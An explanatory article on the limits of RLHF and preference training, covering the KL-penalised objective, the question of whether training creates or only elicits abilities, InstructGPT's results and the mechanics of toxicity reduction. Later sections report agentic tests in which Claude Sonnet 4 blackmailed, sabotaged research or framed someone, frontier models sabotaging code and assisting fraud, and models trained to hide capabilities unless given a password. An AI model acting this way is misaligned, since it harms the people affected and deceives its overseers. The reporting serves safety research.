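# What RLHF can and cannot teach a language model

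## What is RLHF, and what would count as teaching a model something new?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For a large language model, people read several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes RLHF as a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences.

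Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before they used it on text. The forum post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes an earlier demonstration in which around 900 human judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The result was more elegant than a backflip produced by scoring rules that had taken two hours to write by hand. The robot had no prior training, so the backflip was clearly a new ability. A language model has already been trained on an enormous body of text before RLHF, so when its answers improve, it may have gained a new ability or be using an existing one more often. A common view, in line with the second explanation, is that RLHF suppresses unwanted behaviour the trainers already know about but adds no general reasoning ability and does not prepare the model for new kinds of instruction.

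### The training pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a passage's tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make real passages more probable. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities to this stage. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, because documents contain both.

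Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and next-token training continues on those examples, so the model learns to imitate them. Good examples are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

The reward model turns such comparisons into a number. Engineers usually take a language model, remove its final output layer and add one that returns a single score r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to people's choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

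P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. The reward model predicts what a judge will like, which differs from what is true or useful wherever the judges make mistakes.

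In the last step the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the model can move in a single update. The reward model is only an estimate, and unrestrained training tends to find its weak spots: odd answers that score well and that no person would choose. The objective therefore contains a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

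maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / πref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer y, πref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that is ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 2.3β points. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Much of the theoretical case for the claim depends on this solution.

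### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the method by solving the exact solution for the reward, which equals β log[π(y|x) / πref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π(y|x) and πref(y|x) are the answer's probabilities in the tuned and reference models. The extra term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both answers respond to the same prompt. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and ordinary supervised training can raise that probability directly. The reference model stays in the formula, which implicitly keeps the KL penalty in force. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar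 to or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning of settings. It leaves open how well a DPO model generalises outside its training data compared with one trained on an explicit reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance the result of a maths problem. The model receives a reward only when the check succeeds, so flattery and a confident tone have no effect. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on open post-training methods that introduced the name, retains the RLHF objective. It applied RLVR after preference training, also with PPO, and reported targeted gains on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. RLVR is limited in scope because most requests that people make of an assistant have no answer that a program can check.

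### InstructGPT, the standard example

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the full pipeline to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, to produce InstructGPT. The models are now obsolete, but the paper documents the stages in unusual detail, and much of the later argument about RLHF goes back to its findings.

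About 40 contractors supplied the human data. SFT used some 13,000 prompts with example answers, most of them written by the contractors. The reward model used 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts from customers and no new human labels. More than 96% of the data was in English. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the training target was noisy.

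Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). That figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples to get it to follow instructions, so prompting closed part of the gap without further training. Supervised fine-tuning alone closed more of it, and PPO did best. Comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 therefore measure the combined effect of both kinds of training, and only the gain of PPO over supervised fine-tuning comes from RLHF itself. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

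InstructGPT made things up much less often than GPT-3 in tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising a document (21% of the time, compared with 41%). The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are more mixed. Ouyang and colleagues report in their overview that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their detailed results, however, they call the improvements small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

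When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at following both kinds of instruction. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

But the first PPO models scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and a French-to-English translation set. The researchers called this drop an alignment tax. Raising the KL penalty did not fully reverse the drop on SQuAD and DROP, and it lowered the reward considerably. Mixing some pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step worked better. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on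 reading comprehension and translation.

The most suggestive but least systematic observations concern code and languages other than English, both of which were very rare in the fine-tuning data. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT still answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote one, whereas GPT-3 added three more story requests in French. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure either ability, and they note that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered the paper's example question about code roughly half the time.

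Some of InstructGPT's failures suggested the opposite. The model tended to accept questions with false premises, and the researchers suspected that the training set had too few such questions for it to generalise from. It also hedged on simple questions, which they thought was probably because their guidelines had told contractors to reward humility.

### Where the claim came from

Results like these gave rise to the view that RLHF constrains a model without teaching it. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF greatly changed how the model answered, lowered several benchmark scores, and took little computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Later researchers developed this view into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost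 entirely from pretraining.

Writers on AI safety reached a similar view from a different worry. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a digest of earlier posts and comments, was circulating by early February 2023. It lists "superficially aligned agents", which keep the bad behaviour and the capability for it beneath the surface. Its author suspected, as a first approximation, that fine-tuning refines only a network's upper layers. The only example given was Sparrow, a chatbot whose developers had fine-tuned only its upper 16 layers. The list also includes how easily further fine-tuning can undo the training, and the doubt that good behaviour in familiar situations is much evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar ones.

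The same list also includes the opposite complaint, that reinforcement learning already makes base models more capable and could take them much further than imitation can. The author considered this complaint important and gave the one about superficiality low priority. So even at the start, critics of RLHF did not all think that it teaches nothing.

### Capability and propensity

Much of the disagreement eases once we distinguish capability from propensity, since a test score can measure either. A model's capability is what it can do under the best available prompting or light training, and its propensity is what it tends to do when asked in the ordinary way. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. With InstructGPT, for example, telling the model to be polite lowered its propensity to produce toxic text, but telling it to be rude showed that the capability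 was intact.

Nobody can observe a capability directly, and a failed attempt to elicit one proves little. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have discovered latent capabilities in models, sometimes long after release. To study this, they trained models to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary tests without the password miss these capabilities, even though the model has them. Any claim that a base model "could not" do something therefore depends on how hard people tried to elicit it.

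Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw a similar line between what a model tends to do and what it can practically reach. Their position paper, which reports no experiments, argues that the name of a training method doesn't show whether it creates a capability. Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation, but examples from a stronger model can teach behaviour that the trained model would never have produced alone. Reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more frequent if the model stays close to a reference model, even when the result looks like discovery. A higher score after training is consistent with either explanation, so one needs a test of what "new" means. At least four are in use, and they lead to different conclusions.

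### Four tests of "new"

Under the likelihood test, a behaviour is new if the starting model had no realistic chance of producing it before training. The qualifier "realistic" is necessary because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so a strict test of possibility would find almost nothing new. Li and Liu propose the term "accessible support" for the behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets of sampling, search and training. They acknowledge that there is no single way to measure it. The boundary depends on the base model, the sampling method, the standard for success and the available computing power.

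Under the sampling test, a behaviour is new only if the starting model fails even with many attempts. Researchers usually report the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Some behaviours are in what Li and Liu call the tail, which means they are rare in single answers but appear in full with enough samples. Others lie behind a barrier, because they need a chain of individually unlikely steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete solution would turn up once in ten billion attempts. Training that makes the whole chain reliable creates something new by the sampling test. A sceptic can answer that every step was already there and that training added only reliability, and the test cannot settle that dispute.

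The unlocking test instead counts an ability as new only if neither a prompt nor a few examples bring it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain that asking the model is not enough, because a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score. They propose to measure how much a model has to absorb from training data before it performs well. They record the model's loss in predicting each training example's label before it trains on that example, add up these losses, and subtract the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples. The result, in bits, estimates the usable information that training put into the model.

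Suppose a model trains on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its loss starts at 1 bit per question, which is chance, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the loss drops all at once after five questions, the total loss above the final level is about 4.5 bits, which suggests that the model already had the ability. If the loss falls evenly over all 1,000 questions, the total is about 450 bits, and the training is better described as teaching. This measure needs careful interpretation because a model that is only learning the expected answer format also improves quickly at the start.

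Experiments suggest that unlocking a capability a model already has often takes little training. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that when a capability is already present, a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock a large share of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to 50% of the performance gap that the pretrained model starts with. So few parameters can store very little, so most of the skill was probably there already. But 50% is the upper end of the results, and closing the rest of the gap may still require teaching the model something new.

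The transfer test measures whether a model can solve kinds of problems that its training didn't cover, regardless of where the ability came from. If it can, it has acquired something more general than the answers to its training problems. InstructGPT's answers about code are anecdotal evidence of such transfer. But GPT-3 could already explain code when prompted well, so what transferred may have been the habit of answering. Passing the test shows that something general changed, but the change may be only in the model's propensities.

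Suppose a starting model can write good French but replies in French to only one in 2,000 French requests, answering the rest in English. Preference training on French requests then makes it reply in French almost every time. This behavior is new by the likelihood test, because a person who asked the starting model once had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of a French reply. It is old by the sampling test, because 10,000 attempts would produce about five French replies on average, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99%. It is also old by the unlocking test if putting two sample exchanges in French at the top of the prompt is enough to make the starting model reply in French. Now suppose the tuned model also begins to answer German requests in German, although its preference data contained no German. It has then learned something new by the transfer test, a general rule of replying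 in the language of the request. If it still answered German requests in English, it would have learned nothing new by that test, even though its French would be the same.

Which answer matters depends on what one needs to know. The user who wants a reply in French cares about propensity, which the training changed. Someone assessing a dangerous skill has more reason to care about the unlocking test because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, bringing out a latent capability may take so little data and computing power that people with few resources could do it.

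## Why does the RLHF objective mostly reweight answers the model can already give?

The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Many researchers therefore describe RLHF as reweighting, since it makes some of the model's existing answers more common and others rarer. The formula is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that RLHF is superficial, because the factor can be enormous and the formula doesn't describe how training finds good answers.

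### Deriving the solution

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training tries to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / πref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* has four steps:

1. Divide by −β. Maximising J then means minimising Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / πref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].
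2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm: Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].
3. The product πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not generally add up to 1 over all answers. Call its total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution: π\*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. The expression to minimise is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z. Training cannot affect Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model is π\* itself.

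Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a model π scores exactly β × KL(π‖π\*) points lower on the objective than π\*.

In the derivation, the model can set the probability of every answer independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so it can usually only approximate π\*. The result also covers only the prompts used in training, and the network's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises.

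### A worked example

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a request. Helpful answers make up 1%, bland ones 60% and harmful ones 39%, and the reward model scores them 2, 1 and −2. At β = 1 the factors are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.074, 1.631 and 0.053, and dividing these by their sum, 1.758, gives the new probabilities. The other columns repeat the calculation with weaker penalties.

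| Answer | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2 | 1% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 99.7% |
| Bland | 1 | 60% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| Harmful | −2 | 39% | 3.0% | 0.14% | less than one in a quadrillion |

At β = 1, the bland answer gains the most probability, although the helpful one has a higher reward. The bland answer starts out 60 times as common, and one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by only 2.7.

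The harmful answer's probability falls in every column but never reaches zero. At β = 0.5, a million such requests would still produce about 1,400 harmful answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimal model does too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that any standard language model keeps some probability on invalid outputs, however small β is. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for the course of training, in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. The share of bad answers settles between 0 and 1 when there is a KL penalty, but goes to either 0 or 1 when there isn't.

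With the weak penalty in the last column (β = 0.1), a helpful answer that appeared once in a hundred attempts now appears almost every time, even though the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people prefer it to the bland one only 73% of the time. This value of β is not extreme. *Direct Preference Optimization* used it as the default in its experiments and used 0.5 for summarisation.

The change can also be abrupt. Li and Liu use the solution to show that a rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between their old probabilities. For the helpful and bland answers, that ratio is 60, its logarithm is about 4.1 and the lead is one point, so the helpful answer overtakes the bland one at β ≈ 0.24. Its share rises from 32% at β = 0.3 to 71% at β = 0.2. A sudden improvement is therefore poor evidence that a model has acquired a new ability.

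However, weakening the penalty can make the model's answers less varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The paper cites less fluent and less varied text in tasks from translation to story generation as signs of this collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

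We also can't tell from β how far a model has moved from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has reached a chosen distance from the reference. PPO also limits each update. A developer can therefore set a small β and get a model that has moved much less than the formula would allow.

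### RLHF as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the solution as an instance of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. The mathematics predates their work. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that it is the same as the basic proof behind variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior.

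We can apply this reading to the worked example by subtracting 2 from every reward, which doesn't change the solution. The rewards become 0, −1 and −4, and at β = 1 their exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. We can treat these as the chances that a judge approves each kind of answer. Bayes' rule then gives a 4.2% chance that an approved answer is a helpful one, the same figure as in the table.

We could therefore get the optimum without any training, by sampling drafts from the reference model, keeping each one with its approval probability and discarding the rest. The drafts we keep have exactly the distribution π\*. Korbak and colleagues mention this kind of filtering as the simplest way to simulate the posterior with the original model. In the example, we would keep about one draft in four at β = 1, and about one in a hundred at β = 0.1.

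This is the best argument for calling RLHF reweighting, since a perfectly trained model would only do what the starting model could do with a filter on its drafts. A hundred drafts take little compute to generate, and an answer that appears among them is not new by the sampling test. But if the filter had to discard a trillion drafts for each one it kept, nobody could run it. The trained model could then do something the starting model practically could not, even though the same algebra would still apply.

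*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the idea to alignment in general, which it treats as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want. Korbak's experiments suggest that using this evidence from the start of pretraining tends to work better than using it only in fine-tuning, so the pretrained weights also matter. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the Bayesian account is incomplete. For example, the account doesn't explain why average reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

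### Answers the model never samples

If a model initially gives an answer with a probability of one in a trillion, and all other answers earn the same, lower reward, that answer needs a reward lead of about 27.6β (β times the natural logarithm of a trillion) to become as likely as all the others combined. At β = 1 the lead is 27.6 points, and by the Bradley–Terry formula people would have to prefer the answer by odds of a trillion to one. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, a lead of 2.8 points is enough, which corresponds to people preferring the answer about 94% of the time. So when the penalty is weak, RLHF's objective can in principle make an extremely unlikely answer common.

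Training would still be unlikely to find this answer. The algorithm can reward only answers that the model writes, and the chance that the model writes this one in a million attempts is about one in a million. The standard recipe for DPO has the same limitation, because people compare answers drawn from the reference model. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning as taking a cluster of answers that the model already samples and shifting it towards the target, possibly without involving the target's other regions.

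DPO is also meant to work with comparisons from existing public datasets, whose answers may come from a different model. When that model is unavailable, training starts with fine-tuning on the preferred answers. This step is imitation, so it can teach the trained model answers it would never have sampled.

Even without outside answers, many small changes can add up to an answer the model never sampled. Suppose a long solution involves 40 choices, and the starting model gets each one right half the time. Its probability of getting all 40 right is about one in a trillion. If training makes each choice right 98% of the time, a little under half of all attempts succeed, although no single right choice has become even twice as likely. The KL penalty adds up over the steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this fact to show that when training systematically changes a model's reasoning, the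 penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. In the example, the total penalty is about 24β, or 2.4 points of reward at β = 0.1, and the reward gained from a good solution could easily exceed that.

Whether training can teach the model to produce a complete solution depends on whether partial success earns reward. If only complete solutions earn reward, every sampled answer fails and the model has nothing to learn from. If the reward model gives some credit for each correct choice, the model can improve gradually. A typical draft has 20 correct choices, and the best of a thousand has about 30. Rewarding the better drafts raises the average, so the next batch contains even better ones.

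Developers can also repeat the process, with the tuned model as the new reference. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so if the rewards stay the same, n rounds have the same optimum as one round at β/n. Two rounds at β = 1 give the β = 0.5 column of the table, and ten rounds give the β = 0.1 column. The total change therefore has no fixed limit, even with a strict penalty in each round. Collecting new comparisons between rounds helps further, because people then judge answers that the original model rarely wrote.

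### How much a comparison can tell the model

Human comparisons also carry little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and errors reduce that. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% and 63% of comparisons. If we treat the researchers' view as correct and errors as random, each label carries about 0.22 bits in the first study and 0.05 in the second.

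InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking conveys at most 18.5 bits of information, and most of its 36 pairwise comparisons follow from the others. If all 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers and contained no mistakes, together they would have held about 76 kilobytes.

That is enough to describe a style of answering in detail, but very little for teaching a body of facts. It can still change behaviour a great deal, because getting a model to use an ability it already has may take only a few bits. The reward model is itself a pretrained language model, so a modest number of comparisons can train it to reward a quality it can already detect, such as politeness. The limit applies only to the information people contribute. A model may still improve through long training against a good judge, and a program that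 checks answers can return one bit per answer for millions of answers.

### Does a non-zero probability count as an ability?

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) formalise the reweighting idea in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*. They describe RLHF and DPO as forms of contrastive learning, which pull the model towards the distribution of preferred answers and push it away from the distribution of rejected ones. They count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. From this they derive that RLHF does not inherently produce reasoning abilities beyond those of the base model, because the preferred distribution is a reweighted version of the reference model's distribution, and a probability of zero multiplied by any finite weight is still zero.

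The argument is valid, but the definition is so broad that the conclusion is nearly trivial. A language model's last step is a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities and gives every token a positive one. Every answer therefore has a non-zero probability, including correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. An untrained network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give any particular ten-token answer a probability of roughly one in 10⁴⁷. By this definition, it can already answer every question that has a ten-token answer, and pretraining would add no capacity either.

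A defender could require a minimum probability, such as one in a million. That is a more sensible definition, but the corollary no longer follows from it. At β = 0.1, a three-point lead in reward raises the one-in-a-trillion answer from below that threshold to a probability of more than 90%. A defender could also point out that some sampling methods create real zeros by discarding unlikely tokens, but changing the sampler's settings removes them.

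Lv and colleagues applied nine preference methods to Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had judged. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the SFT model scored 32.3%. DPO reached 36.5% and a variant, KTO, reached 41.8%, while another variant, IPO, fell to 3.7%. Seven of the nine methods beat the SFT model on this test. These scores are compatible with amplification, but they don't show whether the SFT model would have solved the extra problems in more attempts.

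### What a comparison leaves out

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how good a model could become if people gave it unlimited, error-free comparisons. They make the simplifying assumption that pretraining gives a language model a fixed set of circuits, each a way of producing answers, and that post-training changes only which circuit handles which question. The model cannot give every question its ideal circuit, because there are far more questions than circuits, or than internal representations to tell the questions apart.

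The trouble is that a comparison records which answer won, and not by how much. Their simplest example becomes clear with numbers. Suppose a model must use one style for three questions, and the styles earn these values:

| Style | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Eccentric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The careful style is best overall, but it never ranks first on any question. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With two points for first place and one for second, the direct style gets 4 points, the careful style 3 and the eccentric style 2, so RLHF picks the direct style.

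Zhao and colleagues' main theorem generalises the example. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal for which the resulting model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of circuits. They think this particularly affects reasoning, because going back to check a step is often unnecessary on any one problem but helps across many. For 50 maths and reasoning questions, they paired correct answers that backtracked with correct answers that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the answers without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. This preference held under both sets of instructions the researchers tried, though people might judge differently.

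The theorem assumes that post-training only reweights fixed circuits, so it cannot prove that claim. The researchers justify the assumption with experiments, including successful reinforcement learning on a single example. Under this assumption, even ideal reinforcement learning with exact scores would only choose between existing circuits, though it would choose well. The theorem does show that comparisons have a disadvantage relative to scores. This is a worst-case result, which guarantees that a bad goal exists but does not establish how common such goals are.

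There are also ways around this failure. If people's choices become less consistent as two answers get closer in value, the inconsistency reveals how strong their preference is. The usual form of the Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption, and earlier work found that it allows optimal learning. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify the assumption in practice and that the failure returns under a different version of the formula. The simplest remedy is to collect a small number of scores. They cite a result from voting theory that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of scores grows with the squared logarithm of the number of options. For a million circuits, that means hundreds of scores rather than millions, up to a constant. Judges could also be told to reward backtracking, if someone already knows it is useful.

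### When training extends what a model can reach

Li and Liu avoid the problem of non-zero probabilities by asking what a model can produce within a practical budget. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against disorder. In their framework, high reward corresponds to low energy, and the KL penalty replaces disorder by keeping the model's answers spread out as they were before RLHF. Minimising this free energy gives the same solution as before. Supervised fine-tuning also fits the framework, where an answer has low energy if it is more common in the training examples than in the model's own output.

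While training stays close to the reference model, they argue, it mainly reweights behaviours within reach, whether the method is supervised or uses rewards. It stabilises common behaviours and can make rare ones common. A behaviour behind a barrier, such as a long chain of unlikely steps, is different: raising the probability of finished answers doesn't help if none ever appear. Li and Liu say that training can then extend the model's reach only by changing how it generates attempts:

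- Search can keep several partial solutions alive and develop them further.
- Rewards for useful intermediate steps can guide the model before it has a final answer.
- Checking programs can filter partial or complete solutions.
- Tools and interaction with an environment can bring in information that the model lacks.

Reinforcement learning can be part of any such system, but Li and Liu object to crediting the reward alone.

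In the 40-choice example, giving credit for each correct choice rewards intermediate steps. An ordinary reward model may already give such credit, since people tend to prefer a mostly right solution to a mostly wrong one. RLHF could then cross a barrier without a separate search procedure. Whether it only reweights the model's existing answers or extends what the model can do would depend on which partial successes the judges notice, and they are more likely to notice them in a short essay than in a long proof with a hidden error.

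Where that line falls also depends on how many samples the model is allowed, so two researchers can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether training created an ability. Li and Liu do say what evidence would help: how often the starting model succeeded with a stated number of samples, where the training answers came from, and whether the reward gave credit before the final answer.

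## How well does preference training suppress unwanted behaviour, and what changes inside the model?

DPO can halve the toxicity of a model's text, and broader post-training has brought some more serious misbehaviour close to zero in tests. Researchers who look inside the trained models usually find that the ability behind the behaviour has survived. This fits the view that preference training only suppresses unwanted behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a well-behaved model needs many of the same abilities.

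### How far known behaviours fall

The cleanest measurements compare one model before and after a single round of preference training. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) did this for four open models with up to 8 billion parameters in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They used DPO to train each model on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia text, with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation in each pair, then gave it 1,199 prompts designed to provoke extremely toxic text. A separate classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic. The average score fell from about 0.5 in every model to between 0.19 and 0.25, a drop of 50% to 62%.

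These scores may overstate how well the training worked, because the researchers always took the most probable next token. A swear word that dropped from most probable to second most probable therefore disappeared from the output. The training also made Llama-3.1-8B worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, rose from about 7 to about 15.

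Recent results for commercial assistants involve more complicated behaviour, and they rarely come from preference training alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional tests. In these tests, the model works as an autonomous agent with a goal it could advance by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

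Anthropic's existing harmlessness training had been almost entirely RLHF on chat conversations without tools. The researchers think this left a gap, which the model filled with what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in such stories. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the assistant did not misbehave, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the transcripts with the preference model from their RLHF pipeline gave an even worse result, probably because that model was poor at evaluating conduct in this setting.

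Changing the transcripts so that the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons for declining helped much more, lowering the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

However, training on situations close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Training on a less similar dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, matched the earlier method on the original test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and did better on the audit. A low rate of misbehaviour on the known test can therefore overstate how much a model has improved.

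Such failures have not disappeared from the industry. A year after the first blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies show that the behaviour occurs but don't measure how often.

### How DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic

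*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of what preference training changes inside a model. It studies GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. At each position in a text, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

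Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which determines what it adds. If x is the stream arriving at the neuron, then:

activation m = GeLU(k · x), and the neuron adds m × v to the stream

GeLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Some value vectors make particular words more probable when a neuron adds them to the stream.

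To find the vectors that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the last layer's stream for 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. It correctly classified 94% of comments not used in training. The probe is a vector that points in the model's "toxic" direction, so they picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction from the model's roughly 98,000 neurons. One of the strongest promotes swear words, another "idiots" and "stupid", and a third sexual terms. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirms that they affect what the model writes.

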